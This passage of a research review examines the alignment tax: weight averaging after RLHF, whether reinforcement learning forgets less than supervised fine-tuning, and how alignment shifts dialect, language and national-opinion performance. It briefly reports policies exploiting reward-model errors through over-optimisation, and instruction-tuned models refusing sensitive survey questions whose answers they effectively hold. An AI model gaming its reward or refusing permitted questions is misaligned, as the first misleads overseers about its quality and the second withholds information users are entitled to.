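where α runs from 0, the model before RLHF, to 1, the model after it. Suppose one weight is 0.40 before RLHF and 0.90 afterwards. With α = 0.2, the averaged weight is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50. If another weight moved from −0.10 to −0.30, its average is −0.14. The calculation is the same for every averaged weight, and the result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the originals. Changing α requires no further training, so a developer can try many values cheaply.

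Averaging two models' weights is different from averaging their answers. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the weights are 2 and 1 before training and 1 and 2 afterwards, both versions double the input, but their midpoint, with weights of 1.5 and 1.5, multiplies it by 2.25. If training had instead changed the weights to −2 and −1, the trained version would still double the input, but both midpoint weights would be zero and the network would always output zero. An averaged model can therefore do better or worse than both originals. Averaging is more reasonable here because one model is a further-trained version of the other.

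Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which reduced the alignment tax in their experiments without lowering the reward. Their formula averages the model's weights from before and after RLHF, and at this setting the earlier weights count for four-fifths. It would be surprising if a model so close to the pre-RLHF one kept all the reward, so anyone reusing the setting should check which model the 0.2 refers to.

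### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input group (layers 1 to 8), a middle group (9 to 17) and an output group (18 to 26). They averaged one group at a time and left the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the input group improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and it also did so in models trained with PPO and DPO.

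Their explanation is that early layers do work that many tasks share, such as representing words. They support it with a simplified mathematical model of two classifiers. Each classifier relies on n features, of which n_o are common to both, and each feature has some chance of failing. If the tasks are alike, averaging multiplies the strength of the combined signal by

√(2n / (n + n_o))

With 20 features each and none in common, the signal is 41 percent stronger. With 10 in common it is 15 percent stronger, and with all 20 in common, averaging adds nothing. Averaging helps because different features are less likely to fail together. If the tasks have nothing in common, it doesn't help either of them. This is a plausible account of the input layers, but the mathematics describes a one-layer classifier, which is very different from a language model.

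Based on this experiment, Lin and colleagues gave each group its own α, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging (HMA). The developer fixes the mean of the three α values, which roughly limits forgetting, and then searches for the combination with the highest reward. With a mean of 0.3, for example, the values might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A weight that RLHF moved from 0.40 to 0.90 would become 0.60, 0.55 or 0.50, depending on its layer.

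To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had the RLHF model generate answers, sampled about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest rewards, and chose the ratios that made those answers most probable. HMA improved on ordinary averaging for models trained with rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Going from three groups to nine raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios let the search overfit to the reward.

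HMA needs no examples of the abilities it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues compared it with AdaMerging, an earlier method that tunes a ratio for each layer on a chosen task. AdaMerging did poorly on common sense when tuned on reading comprehension. This is a serious drawback for preventing forgetting, because nobody can list everything a pretrained model can do.

### Why replay lost on two of three benchmarks

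OpenAI's PPO-ptx is essentially a form of replay, the continual-learning term for training on old data alongside new data. Lin and colleagues tried replay with text sampled at random from OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

Lin and colleagues think the replay sample was too small. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest replay sample would have been about 1.6 billion, or 0.13 percent of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data. (They give even lower shares, 0.01 percent in one place and 0.03 percent in another.) A random sample this small may contain very little of the text that supports a particular ability, such as French alongside its English translation. Averaging doesn't need a sample because it uses the old weights,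 which already reflect all of the pretraining data.

The explanation fits the results but hasn't been tested. One test would be to add more French text to the sample and see whether translation recovers. The finding is also compatible with OpenAI's success, because Ouyang and colleagues compared mixing to a stronger KL penalty, not to averaging. Developers who download an open model often can't use replay anyway, because many companies release the weights but not the pretraining data.

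### Larger models and missing baselines

Lin and colleagues repeated part of the work on two 7-billion-parameter models: Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. They applied HMA with a mean ratio of 0.2. GPT-4 judged how helpful the answers were on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats GPT-4's.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
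|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Averaging improved every score, but most of the gains are small and reported without error margins. The comparison also omits the two models' scores before preference tuning, so it doesn't show how much they had lost or how much of that loss averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues say that HMA doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

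In the OpenLLaMA experiments, the researchers measured reward with their own reward model, and a policy can exploit such a model's errors. A remedy that gave up only the reward gained from those errors would look worse on the trade-off curve than it really was. Using GPT-4 as an outside judge reduces this problem, though GPT-4 has biases of its own.

The baseline is a harder problem, because Lin and colleagues measure the alignment tax from θ0, the instruction-tuned model, which leaves out anything the model forgot during instruction tuning. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) found that scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests tend to fall late in supervised fine-tuning, and suggested biases in the training data as one probable cause. Its remedy also involved merging models, each trained on a different portion of the instruction data. Averaging θ with θ0 can't be expected to restore what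 θ0 had already lost, so a developer would probably have to include the pretrained model in the average or change the instruction tuning.

Most of these benchmarks are also old. They test short-answer reading comprehension, everyday knowledge and translation, but not long reasoning or writing code. A model could keep its full SQuAD score and still get worse at the work people now give it.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested a layer adapter, an added component that lets the user turn the strength of alignment up or down. With Llama-3.1-8B, turning the strength from 0 to 2 left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, almost unchanged, but lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.0 to 54.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU fell from 71.4 to 69.3 and GSM8K from 82.2 to 65.5. TruthfulQA improved in both models, by 6.8 and 4.7 points respectively. The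 paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which understates Qwen's 17-point drop in mathematics. Because the method isn't ordinary RLHF, these figures are better evidence that the alignment tax varies between models than of its size in a typical chatbot. GPT-3 is still by far the largest model measured, since the open models reach only 8 billion parameters.

An average over several benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting by the fall in a model's mean score across a set of tests. Qwen's mean score on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU and GSM8K fell by 6.7 points, but the individual losses were 2.1, 1.4 and 16.7 points respectively.

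## Whether reinforcement learning is what causes forgetting

InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B lost abilities during RLHF. Reinforcement learning could have caused the loss, but so could RLHF's supervised stage or its use of a reward learned from people. Since September 2025, several groups have compared reinforcement learning directly with SFT. Most found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but the main comparisons used rewards that a program can check rather than rewards learned from people.

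### The comparison in RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared forgetting between models that had become equally good at the new task.

They started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained it on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. In the mathematics and chemistry experiments, the SFT models were trained to imitate correct answers from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o). The reinforcement learning models generated their own answers to the same prompts and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

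The researchers measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a set of programming problems, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on these tests hardly changed. The SFT models lost old abilities as they gained new ones, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. This trade-off looked the same for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Like OpenLLaMA-3B, the language models had already been through instruction tuning, so these results don't include anything they lost during that tuning.

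Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the SFT models to imitate a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The table shows the larger models' changes in accuracy in percentage points. IFEval tests instruction-following, and Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target number.

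| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, new task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

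On IFEval, the SFT-trained model also learned more, so part of its extra forgetting may result from that larger gain. This can't explain the extra forgetting on Countdown, where the SFT-trained model learned less and forgot far more.

### Forgetting and distance from the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a tiny network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could succeed in many ways.

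The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent. A developer can measure this divergence without any data from the old tasks, so the finding is useful if it holds up.

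KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The predictor of forgetting is KL(old‖new), which averages log(old probability / new probability) over the old model's answers. It is large when the new model has almost stopped giving answers that the old one often gave. The penalty in RLHF uses the reverse order, KL(new‖old), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, at 93 percent.

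Shenfeld and colleagues also use KL(new‖old) to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the old model. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, A rises to 0.83 and B to 0.17. Both grow by a factor of 1/0.6, so KL(new‖old) is ln(1/0.6), about 0.51. If the model is instead trained to imitate examples that all say B, KL(new‖old) is ln(1/0.1), about 2.30. Both new models are always right, but KL(new‖old) is more than four times as large for the one trained by imitation.

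KL(old‖new) would be infinite for both models, since neither ever gives the old wrong answer. Real training leaves a little probability on every answer. If both models keep 1 percent on the wrong answer, and the imitator also keeps 1 percent on A, the divergence is about 3.20 for the imitator and 1.18 for the other model, so the imitator has still moved further.

A policy that is always right has the smallest KL(new‖old) when it keeps the old policy's relative probabilities among correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the old one under idealised conditions, but they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

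The researchers also tested the idea in the digit experiment by working out which correct labels would change the network least, then using SFT to train it to imitate them. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore cause little forgetting if the examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the gap. It is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written, and it usually lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that sampled fresh answers and learned only from the correct ones behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models behaved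 like SFT. The gap therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than the use of negative examples.

The answers also have to come from a reasonably recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had models write answers once, before training, and then trained them on the correct ones for two epochs. These models forgot a great deal, even though they had written every example themselves. Models that wrote new answers at the start of each epoch forgot little or nothing and still matched ordinary SFT on the new task. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

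The theoretical account simplifies the problem by treating old knowledge and the new task as two separate humps of probability. Reinforcement learning can move the new hump into place without disturbing the old one, while SFT draws probability away from the old hump to cover its examples. Even in this simplified setting, SFT forgets slightly less if the model has only one hump to move, and reinforcement learning also forgets if the new task is very far from anything the model already does.

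### What changes when people supply the reward

Shenfeld and colleagues used checkable rewards, as did Chen and colleagues, so every correct answer got the same reward. A reward model learned from people gives graded scores, so the policy can get more reward by moving from one good answer to another. In the example above, suppose a reward model scores B one point above A and the wrong answer one point below A. With the KL penalty β at 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives B more than 99.9 percent of the time. KL(new‖old) is then 2.30, the same as for imitating B. This policy learned from its own answers but did not stay close to where it started, because the reward model scores B above A.

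Real training may stop well short of that optimum. But Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation show that a policy's learned reward can keep rising as its KL divergence grows, long after its answers have stopped improving. A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, cannot rise further once every answer is right.

InstructGPT's heavy loss on SQuAD during reinforcement learning also points away from *RL's Razor*, although OpenAI's comparison between stages was only approximate.

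The supervised stage may also cause forgetting, since imitation caused the most in the newer experiments. This stage also accounted for most of the decline in InstructGPT's DROP score when prompts had no worked examples.

OpenLLaMA-3B is a harder case for the on-policy account, because it forgot while learning from its own fresh answers. Stale answers probably don't explain this, since Chen and colleagues found that a fresh batch every epoch was enough to reduce forgetting. The selection may explain it better, because each of the ten rounds kept only the highest-scoring of 32 answers to a prompt, instead of every correct one. Choosing the best of N can raise KL(new‖old) by up to ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.50 for N = 32, and ten rounds can add up to much more. Such a large increase would fit the KL account, but confirming it would require measuring that model's KL.

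A direct test would be to train two copies of the same SFT model, one with a checkable reward and the other with a learned reward, and compare their forgetting at the same KL. If forgetting differed, KL would not fully explain it.

### Replications and dissent

Chen and colleagues confirmed that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between KL(old‖new) and forgetting was 0.52. The 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU lost 34.6 points after imitating its own old answers, with a KL of 39, but only 28.9 points after imitating the larger Llama, with a KL of 48. The correlation also combines tasks with very different KL scales. KL was below 62 on IFEval and above 1,200 in one Countdown run, so a single straight line would fit the data badly even if KL predicted forgetting well within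 each task.

A more basic objection is that KL on the new task doesn't measure what happens on the old ones. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent tasks that the models did poorly on, because older ones may have appeared in pretraining. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared accuracy right after training on each task with accuracy at the end of the sequence. The average fell from 59.3 to 48.5 percent with GRPO and from 62.8 to 40.3 percent with SFT. On 11 outside benchmarks, the base model averaged 59.5, the GRPO model 53.1 and the SFT model 44.9.

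Reinforcement learning did better than SFT, but its scores on outside benchmarks still fell by six points, which is too much to call minimal forgetting. Adding a KL penalty on the current task made learning worse and did not reliably improve the final scores. Luo and colleagues instead penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Their model finished with an average of 64.3 on the outside benchmarks, above the base model's average.

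Side effects can also vary with the training task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to act in simulated environments. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, a grid world, cut its score in an online shopping environment from 28.6 to 10.3. Training it instead to answer questions with a search engine raised the shopping score to 47.1.

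Other researchers think the comparisons are unfair to SFT. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) attributes the forgetting to the training settings, above all the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. With better settings, a model trained with SFT learned to answer science questions and then to use tools, while keeping its earlier abilities about as well as one trained with SDFT, a method designed to reduce forgetting. So some reported losses are avoidable, but this doesn't settle the comparison with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried five learning rates for SFT. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting when a model imitated its own old answers, but the model then never caught up on the new task, even with five times as many epochs.

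How much a model forgets also depends on the teacher it imitates. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen and a Gemma model imitated answers from a larger Qwen model, and Gemma forgot much more broadly. The Qwen student beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that it hadn't trained on. These results fit the KL account, because a Qwen teacher's answers are probably closer to what a Qwen student would write. Losses can still be severe with other data and settings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general ability scores by 33.2 points on average.

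Two studies give reason to doubt that any single measure of distance can explain forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted equally far by another measure, and found that one retained 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other 95 percent. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning after SFT, the order used in RLHF. The resulting model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, even though its KL was larger. However, they measured KL on the old tasks and studied one 3-billion-parameter model, so this isn't a direct test of Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor.

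The evidence from finished models is less clear. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from. It counted questions that a model had answered correctly before training and got wrong afterwards, since an unchanged average can hide equal numbers of losses and gains. It also corrected for guessing. If a model scores 70 percent on four-option questions both before and after training, luck alone should turn about three correct answers in a hundred into wrong ones.

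Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and models trained for reasoning with SFT behaved much like those trained with reinforcement learning. The models differed in their data and starting points, so this is weak evidence that the two methods cause similar amounts of forgetting. Some apparent losses were failures of format, such as answering with a number when the test required a letter. Averaging old and new weights, which had helped OpenLLaMA-3B, did not reliably help here. After both instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model, forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved.

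## What preference tuning did to dialects, languages and national opinions

Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints can reveal cultural skew as well as forgetting. Finished chatbots' answers tend to resemble American or Western European opinion, and critics often cite this as evidence of skew, but the pretrained model may already have leaned that way. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models before and after alignment on English dialects, nine languages and opinions from and about different countries. Alignment widened the gap between dialects and moved models towards American opinion, but it also improved several languages. Where they could separate the stages, SFT usually had a larger effect than preference tuning.

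### Four chat models and their earlier versions

The main tests covered four chat models of 7 billion parameters, the pretrained models behind them, and the three SFT checkpoints that were public.

| Chat model | Pretrained model | SFT data | Preference tuning | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Private | PPO | People |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Mixed public datasets | DPO | GPT-4 |
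| Starling | Mistral | Mixed public datasets | PPO | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr Beta | Mistral | UltraChat | DPO | GPT-4 |

Of the four models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's choices, and Meta never released its SFT checkpoint. Ryan and colleagues could therefore measure the overall effect of alignment on Llama 2 Chat and the effect of preference tuning on the other three, but they could not isolate the effect of preference tuning on human choices in any model. Because they used existing checkpoints, they also could not change one design choice while holding the others fixed.

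### English dialects

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying any forbidden words, and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers kept the games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript just before the answer, and had the model supply the word.

The pretrained models were bad at this in every dialect. Llama 2 got about 5 percent right and Mistral about 8 percent, and accuracy differed by roughly one point between dialects. SFT improved Mistral in all three dialects, but by different amounts, which the table gives in percentage points.

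| SFT model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT, later tuned into Zephyr | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat, later tuned into Starling | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

After alignment, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points. Preference tuning had much less effect. It significantly raised Zephyr's score in American English, but none of the changes from OpenChat to Starling was significant.

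Ryan and colleagues conclude that SFT created the disparity, but it may have exposed one that already existed. A model that gets 8 percent right in every dialect may be too weak at the game for differences in comprehension to show. Giving the pretrained models a few solved games first would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, speakers of Indian and Nigerian English get a less capable assistant, and preference tuning caused little of the difference.

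The researchers also tested two models from Chinese companies. The aligned chat version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B did better than the pretrained model, and best in American English, when it had a limit of 100 tokens and its usual chat format. It had seemed worse under a limit of ten tokens, but only because it explained each guess and ran past the limit. Yi-6B, from 01.AI, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian, so American speakers don't always benefit most.

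### Several languages improved

Ryan and colleagues tested chat models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Although the four models were tuned to be English-speaking assistants, they improved significantly in most of these languages on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, and did not get significantly worse in any. Tülu improved in all nine.

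Results were more mixed on TyDiQA, in which the model must copy the answer to a question from a passage. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models did worse in Bengali, by 0.8 percent (Starling) to 12.7 percent (Llama 2 Chat).

Ryan and colleagues attribute these differences to the SFT data. The Allen Institute for AI meant to train Tülu on English, but 13.1 percent of its SFT data was in other languages, mostly from ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT. Starling's SFT data also included ShareGPT. Zephyr's SFT data came from UltraChat, which is 99.9 percent English. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and UltraChat contained none.

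This fits the TyDiQA results well, but it can't be the whole explanation. On Belebele, Tülu improved in Bengali despite having almost no Bengali to learn from, and Zephyr didn't get significantly worse in any language. Some of the gain there probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, a skill that carries over between languages. Retraining Tülu without its non-English examples would show how much they contributed. The finding is still good news for developers, because the multilingual examples were included by accident and English improved too.

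### Opinions from seven countries

Ryan and colleagues measured opinion using 245 survey questions that representative samples in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had answered. One was about the morality of drinking alcohol, which 16 percent of Americans and 86 percent of Jordanians call unacceptable. For each question, they compared the probability that the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it.

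Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A model that answered the alcohol question exactly as Americans do would score 1 for similarity to the United States and about 0.62 for Jordan.

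The table shows, in percentage points, how much more similar Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in other countries. A negative number means the answers were closer to the other country's opinion.

| Compared with | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models moved in the same direction. All of them were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before alignment, and closer to American opinion afterwards. The gap between how closely the models matched American opinion and how closely they matched German or Australian opinion did not change significantly.

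This is direct evidence that alignment can add cultural skew, although the shifts are modest. They are also relative, so the table can't show that alignment moved Llama 2 further from Jordanian opinion. The gap would also widen if the model moved closer to opinion in both countries but moved more towards US opinion.

The shift doesn't require preference tuning either. Yi's chat version had only SFT. It also moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion, even though a Chinese company had aligned it.

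### A reward model with American tastes

The result was different for opinions about countries. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best coffee or the worst cuisine. They answered each question with each of 181 countries and had Starling's reward model score every answer. They ranked the countries on each question, reversing the order when the question was negative, and averaged each country's ranks across the questions.

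The reward model ranked the United States second among countries, behind Morocco, and put North Korea and Western Sahara at the bottom. Across about 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with American opinion in 2017 and 0.85 with American opinion in 2023. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's choices rather than people's, so its skew toward American opinion came from GPT-4 or from the language model it was built on. Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not by itself remove this kind of skew.

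However, the reward model's preferences among countries barely carried over to the chat model trained on its scores. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again by the probability each language model gave the same answers. Starling's ranking closely resembled those of the other Mistral models and had little in common with its own reward model's. The researchers suggest that questions like these didn't come up during preference tuning, so the reward model's scores didn't change the answers. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the finished chatbot shares it, unless the training prompts cover the same subject.

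Ryan and colleagues attribute uneven effects to several design choices, including the prompts, the SFT data and the people who give feedback. They complain that developers rarely report these choices. OpenAI described its labelers when it published InstructGPT, but most human preference datasets released since then don't include this information.

### What finished models leave open

Most studies of cultural skew look only at finished models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They had the models answer the World Values Survey as 63 kinds of people defined by country, sex, age and education. They then measured how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the model's answers match the real group's. A score of 0 is a perfect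 match.

No model did best on its home country. Qwen did worst on Chinese people, with a distance of 0.436, the largest for any pairing of model and country. A model doesn't necessarily share the values of the country it comes from. But these results don't show whether the mismatch came from pretraining, SFT or preference tuning, or from Qwen's being about a third the size of the other two models.

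Llama 2 shows that a finished model's opinions can be a misleading measure of alignment's effect. The chat model is 3.1 points closer to American than to Chinese opinion, but 1.4 points of that gap existed before alignment. For Nigeria, the final gap understates the effect. The chat model is 3.5 points closer to American than to Nigerian opinion, but alignment shifted the gap by 6.0 points, because the pretrained model had been closer to Nigerian opinion.

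Czolgowski and Iyasele also compared Bielik before and after fine-tuning it on the five groups it had represented worst. The fine-tuning used fewer than 1,200 training examples and reduced the mismatch by 16.8 percent. However, it partly moved the problem to other people, since the groups that Bielik represented worst were then older Chinese people instead of older Americans.

The best-known maps of models' values cover only finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced those values. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe one by Tao and colleagues, who placed five GPT models on a chart that arranges countries by how traditional or secular they are and by how much they value self-expression over security. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite a study by Rozado that compared stages and found that chat models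 leaned left on political tests while their pretrained versions were fairly neutral. This suggests that the political lean, at least, appears after pretraining.

Outsiders often cannot test earlier checkpoints of the newest closed models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes putting 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. Such a test can show whether naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that country's opinion, but not which stage of training caused the original mismatch.

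### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Researchers can avoid the limits of released checkpoints by training the models themselves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied SFT and then preference tuning to pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. During training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

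SFT changed the answers early and strongly, and the direction depended on the data. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive, so each model took on the tendency of its data. The datasets' creators wanted models to follow instructions and had no particular views on immigration in mind.

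Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and the related method SimPO, using two popular preference datasets. They say that this stage caused little or no change in values, which fits some topics. But on climate change, PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

They attribute the smaller shifts to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in the small Llama, SimPO by 15 and PPO not at all. With a weaker KL penalty, PPO moved the model further. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's values a great deal if the paired answers differ in values, but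 the size of the change also depends on the method and its settings.

These experiments measure stances, not how closely a model matches any country's opinion. They also used public datasets, and the effects might be larger at a company whose raters often choose between opposing views. Still, the results support Ryan and colleagues' conclusion that a critic who looks only at preference tuning will miss much of the skew.

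### Knowledge lost or knowledge withheld

A model that fails to reflect a country's views may have forgotten them, never learned them, or refused to state them. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is the main cause on the most sensitive subjects. They tested 26 models, including GPT-5, on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, including ones on homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of these and 12.4 percent of harmless questions.

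The researchers scored an answer as one minus its distance from the country's average, measured as a share of the answer scale. Suppose Jordanians average 3.0 on a four-point question. An answer of 2 is a third of the scale away and scores 0.67. A model that refuses to answer has still assigned some probability to each option before writing the refusal. If, among the four options, it put 10 percent on 2, 70 percent on 3 and 20 percent on 4, its average would be 3.1, which scores 0.97.

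On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave openly. The researchers could also switch refusals on or off by altering models' internal activations, which released the hidden answers.

Changes during training also suggest that the knowledge survived. The table shows how OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed on the sensitive questions.

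| Checkpoint | Refusals (%) | Score when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 35.7 | 0.667 |

The model's answers became more accurate than the pretrained model's, so it had not forgotten relative to that checkpoint, but it refused a larger share of questions. Zahraei and colleagues blame preference tuning for the increase. Refusals doubled with DPO, but the larger rise in this model came afterwards, from training on rewards that a program can check. Their evidence against DPO is stronger in Tülu 3 8B, where an internal feature linked to sensitive questions was already present after DPO. They found no such reliable feature in OLMo or Llama.

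The paper therefore shows mostly withheld knowledge, but that knowledge is less impressive than the title might suggest. A difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it vanished when the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. The full spread of the hidden answers did remain closer to the survey results. Reversing the answer labels changed one model's scores by 0.147 per question on average, so the method is unreliable for any single question. The hidden answers also varied only weakly with the country named in the prompt, so models may be withholding a rough idea of regional opinion more than detailed knowledge of Jordan or Egypt. Zahraei and colleagues allow that alignment may have partly counteracted the differences between countries that the models had encoded, but they didn't test this on a pretrained model.

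Refusal explains only some of the failures. On 11 of the 29 sensitive questions, models refused often but were fairly accurate when they answered. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but got the country's views wrong.

Asking how an average Jordanian would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being Jordanian, reduced refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1 to 17.6 percent. It brought the answers closer to the national average but made them less varied than real opinion. Prompting in the local language usually reduced accuracy. When prompted in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English, even though the prompt named the country and the survey results differ between countries.

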